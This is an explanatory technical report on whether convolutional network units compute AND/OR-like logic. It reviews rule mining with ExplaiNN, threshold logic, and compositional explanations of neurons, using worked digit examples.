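# Disjunctive and compositional behaviour in convolutional networks: evidence of rule-like internal structure

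## When a unit in a convolutional network acts like AND or OR

A convolutional neural network is a computer program, usually one that classifies images. It passes an image through a stack of layers, each made of many small detectors called units. The network learns the units' settings from example images. Units near the input respond to edges and short strokes, and units further up respond to larger patterns. The last layer has one unit for each possible answer, so a network that recognizes handwritten digits ends in ten units. In 1989, researchers first demonstrated a convolutional network that recognized digits. In 2012, an eight-layer network called AlexNet was far better than earlier methods at sorting photographs into a thousand categories (Lindsay, 2020, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*).

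The role of the layers in between is less obvious, but they may do something like logic. A unit might respond only when several parts of a digit are present together, which is the logical operation AND (a conjunctive response). Or any one of several variants might be enough to activate it, which is OR (a disjunctive response). If units behaved this way, a network could perhaps be written as a list of if-then rules. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do, but part of the answer follows from the arithmetic inside a unit.

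### What a unit computes

To the network, an image is a grid of numbers. Here is a small 7, with 1 for ink and 0 for blank paper:

```
1 1 1 1 1
0 0 0 0 1
0 0 0 1 0
0 0 1 0 0
0 0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
```

A filter is a smaller grid of numbers, called weights. This one has two rows and three columns:

```
+1 +1 +1
-1 -1 -1
```

Lay the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiply each weight by the pixel under it, and add up the results. Three inked pixels sit above three blank ones, so the sum is 3. Now slide the filter across and down the image, one pixel at a time, and write down the sum at every position. The resulting grid is the filter's feature map:

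```
 3  3  2
 0 -1  0
-1  0  0
 0  0  0
 1  1  1
```

The high numbers mark places where a horizontal stroke has blank paper beneath it. The 1s along the bottom come from the foot of the stem, which looks slightly like such a stroke.

The network then usually applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero, followed by max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each patch of the map. Pooling over the top two rows of this map gives 3. If the writer had placed the 7 one pixel lower, the row "3 3 2" would have moved down one row, and the pooled number would still be 3.

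In the next layer, the filters take feature maps as input instead of pixels, and each filter has a separate grid of weights for each map. "Unit" can mean a whole filter or the filter at one image position. The logic is easiest to see at one position, where the unit computes a weighted sum, adds a constant called the bias, and applies ReLU.

### One sum, several kinds of logic

Suppose a unit has inputs that are either on (1) or off (0), each with a weight of 1, and the unit is on whenever their sum exceeds a threshold. The threshold then determines what sort of logic the unit performs.

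| Inputs | Threshold | The unit is on when | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | both inputs are on | AND |
| 2 | 0.5 | at least one is on | OR |
| 3 | 2.5 | all three are on | AND |
| 3 | 1.5 | at least two are on | 2-of-3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | at least one is on | OR |

A threshold of 1.5 gives AND with two inputs but a looser condition with three, so a threshold can only be interpreted alongside the weights. In a real network, the bias replaces the threshold, and a bias of −1.5 has the same effect as a threshold of 1.5. Training sets both the bias and the weights, so engineers don't choose which units act as AND and which act as OR.

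The 2-of-3 case is an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, built a method for extracting such rules from small trained networks, and pointed out that they include both AND (M = N) and OR (M = 1). In their example with a negative weight, a unit has equal positive weights from inputs B, C and D, and a negative weight of the same size from E. An active E lowers the unit's total input, so the condition that helps turn the unit on is "not E". With weights of 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1.5, the unit is on exactly when at least 3 of {B, C, D, not(E)} hold. Expressing this with only ANDs takes four separate rules.

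Cingillioglu and Russo (2021), in *pix2rule*, turned the role of the bias into a design. They code false as −1 and true as +1, and compute the bias from the weights:

bias = δ × (largest weight − sum of the weights), taking all weights by size and without sign.

For two weights of 1, the bracket equals −1. If δ is 1, the bias is −1 and the total is positive only when both inputs are true. Changing δ to −1, with the same weights, makes the bias +1, and the total is then positive when either input is true. During training, δ moves gradually from 0 towards 1 or −1, and the layer behaves increasingly like a set of ANDs or ORs.

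Max pooling is another kind of OR, in which the alternatives are positions. The pooled number is high if the stroke appears at one position, or one pixel lower, or one pixel to the left. The designer builds this OR into the network, so training doesn't have to produce it. A unit's response to a 7 in several places is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about alternatives.

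### Simple and complex cells

The pairing of a selective step with a tolerant one is older than convolutional networks and comes from research on the cat's visual cortex. Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from single cells there and found two main types. A simple cell responds to a line or edge at a particular angle and position. A complex cell also has a preferred angle but tolerates some change in position. In schemes they called "obviously tentative", they proposed that a simple cell adds up signals from cells whose small round fields lie along a straight line on the retina, and that a complex cell takes its input from several simple cells with the same preferred angle and slightly different positions. An edge anywhere in the complex cell's field would then excite at least one of those simple cells, which would excite the complex cell.

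Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, turned the scheme into a working program, the forerunner of today's convolutional networks. Its S-cells (for simple) detect features, and each of its C-cells (for complex) responds strongly whenever at least one S-cell in its area does. In Fukushima's illustration, a second-stage S-cell that detects the letter A combines an AND, a condition on layout and a NOT. It responds only when three features are present: the peak of the letter and the two junctions with its crossbar. These features must also be in the right arrangement, and the cell stops responding if they shift too far relative to each other. Features foreign to an A, such as loose line ends, must be absent. Fukushima offered this as a sketch of how the trained network works and warned that the exact features would vary.

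The simulation presented the digits 0 to 4 to the network 20 times each, without labels. Afterwards, each digit activated its own cell in the last layer, wherever it appeared in the image. The network could also learn all ten digits, but only with careful tuning.

Later papers make the logical reading explicit. Li and Wang (2023), in *Simple and complex cells revisited*, describe simple cells as AND-like and complex cells as OR-like. *A hierarchical framework for object recognition* (2014) matches "and" with convolution and "or" with pooling. *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm* (2014) describes models of this family as alternating layers of conjunctive and disjunctive units. As a description of the architecture, this is reasonable for pooling but too strong for convolution. A convolution is a weighted sum, and as the table shows, a weighted sum can act as an AND, an OR or anything in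 between, depending on values learned in training.

### Graded activations

A worse problem is that real units have graded outputs rather than being on or off. A ReLU unit can output any number from zero upwards, and Fukushima's cells were graded too. If a faint pen leaves pixels of 0.5 instead of 1, the stroke filter above gives 1.5 for the top of the 7 instead of 3.

Take a unit with two inputs that computes max(0, a + b − 1). On inputs of 0 and 1 it is a perfect AND. Other inputs break it:

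| a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the fourth row, one strong part produces the same output as two parts together. For example, if a detects loops and b detects strokes, a bold enough loop has the same effect as a loop with a stroke. In the last row, both parts are faintly present and the unit does not activate.

The usual remedy is to binarise the inputs, counting values above a chosen cut-off as on and the rest as off. No cut-off works for this unit. If the cut-off for a is below 1, the second and fourth rows look identical (a on, b off), though their outputs are 0 and 1. If it is 1 or higher, the first and third rows look identical, again with different outputs. This is true wherever the cut-off for b is set, so no rule based on the two on/off inputs, whether AND, OR or any other, can predict this unit's output.

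One solution is to allow several conditions per input. If a and b take only the values 0, 1 and 2, the unit is active exactly when both are at least 1, or a is 2, or b is 2. This rule is correct, but it is longer and contains an OR that a reader would not expect from the AND in the first three rows.

The other solution is to limit the inputs. If neither a nor b can exceed 1, then a + b − 1 is positive only when both parts are present to some degree, so the unit acts like AND. Towell and Shavlik relied on a similar limit. They assumed that every unit's activation is near 0 or near 1, and they considered this a mild assumption because the units used at the time mapped any sum into that range, and a small change made the mapping almost a step function. ReLU has no upper limit, so the assumption does not carry over to most modern image networks.

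The logical layers in Cingillioglu and Russo's network have a ceiling, but the network still lost accuracy when it was converted to clean rules. They trained it to judge relations between shapes, such as whether two match, then deleted weights that seemed unnecessary and rounded the rest to fixed values. In one version, trained on 1,000 images from a mixture of tasks, accuracy on unfamiliar shapes fell from about 99% to 55%, which is close to chance. With 5,000 training images, it fell only from 99% to 92%. A network built for logic can therefore still depend on weights that lie between the fixed values.

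This is less of a problem for OR when it is computed by max pooling, because the largest of several numbers exceeds a threshold exactly when at least one of them does. An OR computed by a sum can fail. With a threshold of 0.5, two inputs of 0.3 together activate the unit, although neither would alone.

### A 9 and a 7

Two digits will serve as running examples. The first is a 9, which is a loop above a stroke. The online lesson 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?* starts from this sort of decomposition, and expresses the hope that some unit late in a digit network responds to any loop near the top of the image. (It is presented there as what one might hope for in a perfect world.)

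Suppose the network does have loop detectors and stroke detectors, and a unit in the next layer activates only when both do. The unit still may not detect 9s specifically. If pooling has already reduced each feature map to a single number for the whole image, the unit's inputs indicate only that a loop and a stroke appear somewhere in it. A 6 meets both conditions, so the unit acts like AND for parts that occur together in any arrangement.

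To separate the 9 from the 6, the unit's weights must depend on position, with positive weights for loops in the upper half and for strokes in the lower half. With on/off inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, a 9 scores 2 and turns the unit on. A 6 scores 0 because its loop and stroke are in the wrong halves. This response is compositional because it requires several parts in a particular arrangement and is built from units that detect those parts. Later layers can't recover the positional information that pooling discards, so the network must preserve enough of it for this unit to use. Fukushima pooled a little at each stage so that tolerance for shifts would grow gradually.

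*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit with this kind of layout in InceptionV1, a network trained on photographs. The unit detects cars, and its weights favour windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. The weights are good evidence that the unit's response depends on how the parts are arranged. They do not show by themselves that both parts are necessary, because very prominent wheels might be enough, just as a = 2 was enough above.

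The second example is a 7, which some people write with a short bar across the stem and others without. A network should accept both, and there are two quite different ways to do so. One is to have a unit for the plain 7 and another for the crossed 7, and a third unit that responds to either. The other is to have a single unit for "top bar and slanting stem" with a weight of zero for the crossbar. In logical notation the first version is

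(top bar AND stem AND crossbar) OR (top bar AND stem AND NOT crossbar),

which simplifies to "top bar AND stem", the second version. With on/off inputs the two designs give the same answer for every image that anyone could draw. To find out whether a network treats the two 7s as separate cases, one has to look at its internal units as well as its answers.

Olah and colleagues found a pattern they call "unioning over cases" in how InceptionV1 recognises dog heads. Separate pathways detect heads facing left and heads facing right, each inhibiting the other, and later units respond to both. The network could instead have recognised dog heads from a "jumble" of eyes, fur and snout in any order.

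A unit can also act as an OR over unrelated things. Another unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Formally it is as much an OR as the union of the two dog heads, but cats and cars have no evident relation to each other. Units like this are called polysemantic, and one proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. Because the useful kind of OR and this kind have the same logical form, telling them apart requires knowing what the alternatives are and how the rest of the network uses the unit's output.

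### Why the existence of rules proves little

The formula for the 7 is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), meaning it is an OR of ANDs. Beck and Fürnkranz (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning*, explain how this form corresponds to both a list of rules and a small network. Each AND is one rule ("if there is a top bar and a stem and a crossbar, then it is a 7"), and the OR means that satisfying any one rule is enough. In the network, each rule is an AND unit, and a layer of these units feeds a single OR unit.

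Any formula built from on/off conditions can be put into DNF, so the fact that a network can be written this way is not evidence that it has learned rules. The small grid used for the 7 has 30 pixels, which allows about a billion black-and-white images. We could write each image that a network classifies as a 7 as an AND over the 30 pixels, then join them all with OR. The resulting rules would agree with the network on every image, even if the network had learned nothing.

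Beck and Fürnkranz use parity, whether an odd or even number of conditions hold, to illustrate how flat and layered rule sets differ in length. For five conditions, a flat DNF needs 16 rules, but 8 shorter ones are enough if rules can define intermediate concepts and build on them. For twenty conditions, the counts are 524,288 and 38. A convolutional network also builds on intermediate results, layer after layer, so a flat list of rules describing it may be impractically long even where the network is fairly compact.

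Here, a rule system is a set of explicit if-then statements over named conditions that determines the output. "There is a loop in the upper half" is a better condition than "pixel 17 is dark". To usefully describe a digit-classifying network as a rule system, one would have to find units that represent conditions like the loop, and show that a manageable number of rules over them reproduces the network's answers, including for digits with bold loops or faint strokes.

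## Mining rules between layers from a network's activations

One way to look for such rules is to show a trained network thousands of images, record which units turn on, and search the record for regularities, much as supermarkets search receipts for products that people buy together. *What's in the Box?* (Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken, 2021) presents an algorithm called ExplaiNN that does this. Its rules have the form X → Y, where the head X and the tail Y are sets of units in different layers. For instance, 9 → {loop, stroke} means that when the label is 9, the loop unit and the stroke unit are usually both on.

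A digit network computes from strokes to digits, but the arrow in these rules points the other way. In these experiments, the head always comes from the later layer and the tail from the earlier one. The rule above therefore describes what 9s have in common. It doesn't establish whether a loop and a stroke are enough to make the network answer 9, and it would still be true if every 6 turned on the same two units, so the rules can't replace the network as a classifier.

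### From activations to a table

Fischer and colleagues count a unit as on when its output is above 0, the natural cut-off for ReLU. Each image becomes one row of a table, with a column for every unit and, if the rules start from the output layer, a column for every class. In a convolutional layer, each filter has a separate column for each image position.

They acknowledge that this may discard activation strengths that later layers use. That would be a serious loss for the unit max(0, a + b − 1), because no rule over on/off inputs can predict its output.

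Standard methods for finding rules in such a table keep every rule that is frequent enough or passes a statistical test, and they typically return far too many, with millions of rules even for small tables. ExplaiNN instead scores a whole set of rules at once, using the minimum description length principle. The best set gives the shortest exact description of the table, counting the length of the rules themselves.

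### Counting the bits

Without rules, you would send someone each column separately so that they could rebuild the table exactly. If a column has 40 ones in 100 rows, there are C(100, 40) ways to place them, and identifying the right one takes log₂ C(100, 40) = 93.47 bits. Stating how many ones the column has takes another 3.72 bits for a table of this size.

With a rule X → Y, you first send the column for X. Then, among the rows where X is on, you send which also have Y on. The receiver can now fill in the 1s for those rows in every column of Y at once, and you send the remaining 1s in the usual way.

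The paper's supplement, *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, works through an example with 100 rows and four columns, A to D. The letters have no meaning in the supplement, but it helps to read A as the label 9, B as a loop unit, C as a stroke unit and D as something unrelated. A is on in 40 rows, B in 35, C in 33 and D in 35. The candidate rule is A → BC, and B and C are both on in 30 of the 40 rows where A is on.

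| Part of the message | Bits without the rule | Bits with A → BC |
|---|---|---|
| Column A | 93.47 | 93.47 |
| Which 30 of the 40 A rows have both B and C | – | 29.66 |
| Column B | 89.82 | 26.17 (5 ones left) |
| Column C | 87.93 | 17.30 (3 ones left) |
| Column D | 89.82 | 89.82 |
| Fees for the four columns | 14.88 | 14.88 |
| The rule itself | – | 13.14 |
| **Total** | **375.92** | **284.44** |

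The rule adds about 43 bits to the message and removes about 134 from columns B and C, so it is well worth keeping.

The same calculation also filters out coincidences. If B and C were unrelated to A and to each other, they would both be on in only about 5 of the 40 rows. Writing the rule and stating where it holds would then take about 32 bits and save about 11, so adding the rule would make the message about 21 bits longer.

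The score also distinguishes units that appear together from units that merely appear with the same label. Fischer (2022), in *more than the sum of its parts*, a doctoral thesis that retells this work, explains that the pair of rules A → B and A → C suits units that each tend to accompany A independently, while A → BC suits units that accompany it jointly. Suppose B and C each occur with A only in those 30 rows of the toy table. Two separate rules would require sending the same list of rows twice, at 29.66 bits each time, plus the bits needed to write a second rule, while the joint rule would require sending the list only once.

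### Heads and tails that tolerate exceptions

Real activations are noisy, and a strict rule fails if even one unit is off. ExplaiNN therefore gives the head and tail each their own threshold, which turns them into M-of-N conditions that can range from AND to OR. The algorithm chooses the thresholds that give the shortest message.

A loose tail needs corrections because the receiver has to rebuild the table exactly. Take the rule A → BCDE with a tail threshold of 3. In a row where A, B, C and D are on but E is off, the rule holds. The receiver fills in ones for all four tail units, and a separate correction flips E back to 0. If only two of the four are on, the rule doesn't hold for that row, and the sender transmits the actual values. Both kinds of correction add bits to the message.

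Fischer and colleagues introduced the thresholds mainly to deal with noise, and remark that a threshold of 1 "coincidentally" amounts to OR. A 2-of-3 head could reflect three units that respond to the same thing and occasionally fail, or a regularity that requires any two of three conditions. The score doesn't distinguish these cases because it measures only how well the rule compresses the table.

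### Searching for a good set

With 10 labels and a layer of 64 units, there are 2⁷⁴ possible rules (about 2 × 10²²) before counting thresholds, and far more possible sets of rules. That is too many to score, so ExplaiNN builds a set greedily in two stages.

The first stage generates rules with one unit in the tail. For each tail unit, the algorithm lists the head units for which the tail unit is on in more than a share θ of the rows where the head unit is on. Suppose θ is 50%, and a tail unit is on for 95% of 9s, 90% of 4s, 55% of 8s and fewer than half of every other digit. The list is then 9, 4, 8. The algorithm scores the heads {9}, {9, 4} and {9, 4, 8} and keeps the best one if it shortens the message. When the head contains ordinary units instead of class labels, the algorithm also scores every threshold from OR to AND.

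The second stage merges rules. If the set contains "4 or 9 → a" and "4 or 9 → b", the algorithm scores "4 or 9 → {a, b}" as a replacement. If the heads differ by no more than a set number of members, it scores both their union and their overlap. The algorithm stops when no merge shortens the message further.

This search can miss an AND. Suppose ExplaiNN runs in the network's own direction, with the earlier layer in the head, and a later unit is on exactly when a loop and a stroke are both present. If only a third of the images with loops also contain strokes, the later unit is on in only a third of the images with loops. With θ at 50%, the loop is left off the list, even though loop AND stroke predicts the unit perfectly. Setting θ to 0 would include the loop but make the search much longer, and the algorithm would still only score heads made from the top of the list downwards.

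Fischer and colleagues tested the search on artificial tables of 10,000 rows containing between 10 and 500 planted rules, each with up to five members in the head and five in the tail. When only one member of a head was on at a time, as with class labels, ExplaiNN recovered most of the rules and returned no redundant ones. In a second series, with 100 rules whose head members occur together, it coped with noise even when nearly as many entries were noise as signal. The algorithm is therefore good at finding regularities in a table, but these tests don't establish whether such regularities describe a network's computation.

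Mining rules from real networks on ordinary hardware took minutes for digits and up to six hours for photographs. It produced between a few hundred and 3,000 rules.

### Strokes that digits share

Fischer and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, using 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The network has two convolutional layers of 3 by 3 filters, 20 in the first and 40 in the second, with 2 by 2 max pooling. It then has a layer of 64 units and ten output units. It classified 99% of the test images correctly. The researchers mined rules from the ten labels directly to each convolutional layer, so the tail of each rule is a set of image positions at which a filter is on.

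They single out three filters:

- Filter 2 in the first layer produced rules that cover several digits at once. One group of positions corresponds to the stroke at the top left that 4s and 9s share.
- Filter 36 in the second layer looks like a detector of horizontal edges. The same positions in its map capture the top stroke of 0, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. (A 7 has a top bar too, but it isn't on the list.)
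- Filter 12 in the first layer responds to the surroundings of a digit, so that its active positions form a sort of negative.

The paper compares the rules with two common ways of visualising a filter. One averages the filter's activations over all images of a digit, which for filter 2 mostly reproduces the digit's shape. The other creates a prototype, an artificial image adjusted until it activates the filter strongly, which for filter 2 looks like a maze. The rules are more informative than either.

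But much of the information in these rules is about digits, not the network. Filter 2 covers nine pixels at a time and applies the same weights at every position, so it can't contain anything specific to 4s and 9s, or to the top left of the image. The rule arises because people who write 4s and 9s put ink in the same place, and a filter that responds to that kind of ink will be active there. An untrained filter with random weights would quite possibly produce similar rules. Mining an untrained network would be an easy way to test how much training contributes.

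Filter 12 may act as a simple NOT, responding to blank paper and switching off when ink is present, although the paper doesn't report the filter's weights. A first-layer unit can do this if it has a positive bias and negative weights. A blank patch adds nothing to the weighted sum, so the bias alone keeps the output above 0, while ink can push it down to 0. ExplaiNN cannot express "not ink" as a condition. In the thesis, Fischer suggests adding negation to the rules, arguing that networks, like people, make use of absent features.

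### Dogs, arches and a jackfruit

Fischer and colleagues also applied ExplaiNN to two networks trained on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in a thousand categories. One was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. They studied the other, VGG-S, more closely. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer.

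Many rules between the labels and the last hidden layer connect several classes to a group of units. One rule has seven breeds of dog in its head, including the pug and the Pekinese, and five units in its tail. A prototype for all five units together shows the flat face typical of these breeds, while the prototypes for single units are hard to interpret. Other groups are linked to the arches of viaducts and triumphal arches, the tusks of elephants, and the red beaks of three kinds of bird. One pair of units is linked to both jackfruits and squirrel monkeys. The top of a squirrel monkey's head resembles a jackfruit, a comparison suggested in the supplement.

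The five-unit dog face is a reasonable argument for studying groups, since examining units one by one will miss a feature spread over several of them. Still, the evidence rests on visual judgement of pictures, and the paper shows a selection from hundreds of rules. It doesn't report how often ExplaiNN's groups give clearer prototypes than groups of equally active units chosen in a simpler way.

The Great Dane class comes closest to the example of the plain and the crossed 7. Great Danes' coats vary in colour and pattern, and the prototype for the whole class is muddled. ExplaiNN found three rules with Great Dane in the head, each leading to a different group of units, and the prototype for each group shows a different type of coat. The network seems to treat the coats as separate cases and combine them only at the output.

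Each group may well be on for one coat and off for the others, but the rules show only that each group is often on for Great Danes. If θ was above one third, every unit in the three tails was on for more than a third of the Great Danes, so among any three units, one from each group, at least two must be on for some of the same dogs. Sorting the photographs by coat and counting how often each group is on would be a direct check.

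### What the paper shows about composition

The abstract lists compositionality among the findings, but for digits the paper doesn't test whether a unit needs both the upper and lower halves, or whether it would still respond if the halves were swapped. The closest it comes is the filters above, whose rules connect a position in the image to a label without involving any unit that combines positions.

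The evidence for composition comes from photographs of totem poles. Fischer and colleagues ran ExplaiNN repeatedly on VGG-S, using the tails from each step as the heads for the next. This gave a chain of rules linking the label "totem pole" to a group of units in the last hidden layer, that group to another in the layer before, and that second group to filters in the last convolutional layer. Prototypes for the two groups in the fully connected layers resemble the carved animals on totem poles. The convolutional filters correspond to parts: vertical structures in the middle of the image, and a roof-like shape with eyes at the top.

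A second chain starts from nine breeds of dog. Its filters respond to things like paws and legs at the bottom of the image, dog faces and clouds at the top, and horizontal edges that resemble a dog's back. The prototypes further up show animals from the side. The paper treats this as a sign of overfitting, since many training photographs show dogs from that angle.

The chains make it plausible that VGG-S has detectors for parts, and that these are active in characteristic places. They are much weaker evidence that any later unit requires several parts together, or depends on their arrangement, as a compositional response must. If nearly every photograph of a totem pole includes the top, the filters for the top will appear in the chain whether or not any later unit depends on them. Testing for this dependence would require covering the top of the pole, or moving it to the bottom, and checking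 whether the later units turn off.

### Cutting the connections

The paper's strongest experiment goes beyond association by changing the network's weights. For each ImageNet class, Fischer and colleagues zeroed the weights to the class's output unit from every unit in the last hidden layer that appeared in a rule for that class. They then measured how many of the class's images VGG-S still recognised. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of weights at random.

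For every class, accuracy fell much further than with random weights, and for most it fell to zero. The network often predicted a closely related class instead, such as "spotted salamander" for a fire salamander or "monastery" for a palace. So the output units rely on the units that the rules identify.

Removing random weights is a weak baseline, though, because many of the weights leading to an output unit will be negative, close to zero, or attached to units that are seldom on for that class. Removing those does little harm, and removing the negative ones may even help. A harder test would be to remove the same number of weights from the units that contribute most to the class on average. If the damage were similar, the rules would have added little beyond a simple ranking of units by average contribution.

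The experiment also can't separate AND from OR, because it removes all the groups together. Take a class with two groups of units in its rules:

| Connections removed | If the class needs both groups (AND) | If either group is enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| None | The network recognises the class | The network recognises the class |
| Group 1 only | It fails on all images | It fails only on images that lack group 2 |
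| Both groups | It fails on all images | It fails on all images |

The two differ only in the middle row. For Great Danes, removing the group for one type of coat should make the network miss dogs with that coat but still recognise the others. Fischer and colleagues had everything they needed to run this test, but they report only the equivalent of the bottom row.

### The same units after fine-tuning

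Fischer and colleagues compared the original VGG-S with a version fine-tuned (trained further) on about 8,000 photographs of 102 kinds of flower. They mined rules between the flower labels and the last hidden layer, and made prototypes for the units in the rules' tails. The prototypes showed the shapes and colours of the flowers.

They then made prototypes for the same units in the original network, which was not trained to classify these flowers. The shapes and patterns were almost identical, but the colours were paler. In both networks, some of the prototypes had eyes or beaks. The paper concludes that fine-tuning mostly rerouted existing information and did not teach the network new features.

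This suggests that the output layer may be assembling new classes out of old parts. It is less clear how firmly the pictures support this. The supplement calls them "a strong indication" that the information was already there. The corresponding passage in Fischer's thesis, written a year later, says only that this "might be an indication", though the thesis repeats the firmer conclusion elsewhere. One could test the idea by freezing the original network, retraining only the output layer on the flowers, and comparing the accuracy with that of the fine-tuned version.

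### An OR in a rule and an OR in a unit

Many of these rules have an OR in the head, as in "4 or 9" or "viaduct or triumphal arch". For rules that start from class labels, the search covers only heads of this kind, as the supplement explains, since an image has only one label and "4 and 9" would never be true. These rules therefore mean that several classes share a unit, and they aren't evidence that the unit computes OR.

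Three imaginary units show how little the head reveals about what a unit computes:

| What turns the unit on | Rule that ExplaiNN could find |
|---|---|
| A stroke at the top left | 4 or 9 → unit |
| The open top of a 4, or the closed loop of a 9 | 4 or 9 → unit |
| A plain 7 or a crossed 7 | 7 → unit |

The first unit detects a single feature, yet its rule has an OR in the head. The second is disjunctive and gets the same rule. The third is also disjunctive, but its rule has no OR because both of its alternatives have the same label. An OR in the head is therefore neither required for a disjunctive unit nor proof of one.

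The butterflies in ImageNet are a real case of the same ambiguity. One rule connects two kinds of butterfly and the agaric, a mushroom with a dotted cap, to a group of three units. According to the supplement, the prototype shows dotted wings at an angle that makes them resemble the cap. These units may detect one thing, a dotted dome, or they may respond to wings and caps separately. A prototype can't settle this, because it is a single optimised image and may well blend the alternatives.

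The labels in one of the paper's figures add to the confusion. The figure shows which units go with Siberian huskies and which with malamutes, two similar breeds. Some units go only with the husky and seem to capture its sharper head, some go only with the malamute and seem to capture its fluffier fur, and some go with both. The figure labels the shared group "Siberian husky AND Malamute". No photograph is labelled as both breeds, so the head of that rule must be an OR, and the AND means only that the units go with both classes. The "AND NOT" in the other two labels likewise describes which rules a unit appears in, since ExplaiNN's rules have no NOT.

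Between hidden layers, several units in a head can be on at once, so a threshold of AND or OR there reflects the data. The rules still describe which activations occur together, not which cause which. Suppose one unit responds to grass and a later one responds to dogs. If most dogs in the photographs are on lawns, the rule dog → grass can shorten the message even when the weight between the two units is zero. Conversely, a rule for a strong connection that matters for only a few images may save fewer bits than it takes to state. The weight-cutting experiment addresses this problem for the output layer. The paper reports no such experiment for the deeper steps in the totem pole chain.

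### Later work

No one else seems to have published a test of ExplaiNN, and few papers mention it. A later revision of the survey *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) includes it as an application of an earlier rule-mining method by Fischer and Vreeken. Several newer methods address parts of the problem.

*On GNN explanability with activation rules* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that classify graphs (sets of nodes joined by links). It also counts a unit as on when its output is above 0, but its rules run in a different direction, from units to answers. An example is "if units 1 and 6 are both on at some node, the network chooses class 1". The conditions use only AND. As with ExplaiNN, a new rule must add information to the rules already in the set, and the method penalises longer rules. A rule from units to answers is closer to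 a statement about what leads to an answer, although it too summarises which activations and answers occur together.

Mihelčić, Grubišić and Keber (2025), in *A redescription mining framework for post-hoc explaining and relating deep learning models*, search for rules that hold in both directions. They score each rule by dividing the number of cases that satisfy both sides by the number that satisfy at least one. Suppose a loop unit is on for every 0, 6, 8 and 9 and for nothing else. The one-way rule 9 → loop has no exceptions, even though the unit does not distinguish 9s from the other three digits. With equally many images of each digit, the two-way rule "9 if and only if loop" scores only 0.25.

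Their rules can also contain NOT, and they use ranges, such as "between 0.98 and 1.41", instead of an on/off cut-off. One example, from a network that predicts dementia, links ranges for three units to ranges for several cognitive tests and biological measurements. Twelve patients satisfy both sides and 16 satisfy at least one, which gives a score of 0.75. Ranges like these could describe the unit max(0, a + b − 1) better than a single cut-off can, but the rules are still associations. With only 16 patients, the exact boundaries also may not mean much.

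*NeurFlow* (2025) identifies the important units in each layer, clusters them by the visual features they encode, and analyses how clusters in neighbouring layers interact. *Prophecy* (2025) presents a tool that extracts on/off activation rules for a given label and can optionally try to prove them. A proved rule would cover every input that meets its conditions, including inputs absent from the data used to extract it.

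## Describing a single unit by a logical formula

ExplaiNN groups units automatically, but people chose names such as "dog face" or "dotted wings" by looking at pictures. Other methods name units automatically, one at a time. They record where in a set of photographs a unit is active and look for a description that covers the same places. The original method, network dissection (Bau et al., 2017), uses a single label as the description. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended the method to logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

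### Matching a unit to labelled regions

Network dissection needs photographs in which people have outlined and named what is visible. Mu and Andreas used a collection with 1,105 labels for scenes, objects, parts and colours. A pixel can have several labels, such as "bed" and "white", and a scene label such as "bedroom" covers the whole photograph.

The method runs the photographs through the network and stretches the unit's feature map to the size of each photograph. It then binarises the map, counting the unit as on at the 0.5% of positions, across the whole collection, where its activation is highest. Finally, it compares these pixels with the pixels under each label, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

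IoU = (pixels where the unit is on and the label applies) ÷ (pixels where at least one of the two is true)

The score is 1 if the two sets of pixels are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The label with the highest score becomes the unit's description.

Scores simpler than IoU can mislead. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a unit that is on for three pictures of pets, two of dogs and one of a cat. A score that measures only how many of these pictures a label covers rates "animal" as highly as "pet", since both labels apply to all three. If the score is instead based only on whether the label applies to pictures where the unit is off, "dog" is rated as perfect, even though it misses the cat. IoU penalises both missed pictures and wrongly included ones, and gives "dog" 0.67.

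### A formula scored by hand

Here are a 9, a 6 and the small 7 from earlier. Ink is #, and X marks ink where an imaginary unit is on:

```
. X X X X     . # . . .     X X X X #
. # . . #     . # . . .     . . . . #
. X X X X     . # . . .     . . . # .
. . . . #     . # # # #     . . # . .
. . . . #     . # . . #     . . # . .
. . . . #     . # # # #     . . . . .
```

The unit is on at 12 pixels. Suppose there are three labels: "loop", "top bar", and "nine", which covers the whole image of the 9, as "bedroom" covers a whole photograph. The loops have 20 pixels, 10 in each digit, and the unit is on at 8 of them. Together the two sets cover 12 + 20 − 8 = 24 pixels, so the IoU is 8/24, or 0.33.

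| Formula | Pixels in both | Pixels in at least one | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| loop | 8 | 24 | 0.33 |
| top bar | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| nine | 8 | 34 | 0.24 |
| loop OR top bar | 12 | 25 | 0.48 |
| loop AND nine | 8 | 14 | 0.57 |
| (loop AND nine) OR top bar | 12 | 15 | 0.80 |

Network dissection would stop at "loop". Mu and Andreas's method would go on to the last row.

It is possible to try every formula with three labels, but 1,105 labels connected by AND, OR and AND NOT give about 12 billion formulas of length three, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. The algorithm scores each label on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends these with every other label in every possible way, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this step up to a chosen length. In the toy example, even a beam of one would succeed, going from "loop" to "loop AND nine" to the formula in the last row.

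### Why AND means something different here

In this literature, a "compositional explanation" is any formula built from labels. "Loop OR top bar" counts as one, although it describes a purely disjunctive response. This report has so far used "compositional" in a much stronger sense, for a response to several parts in a particular arrangement.

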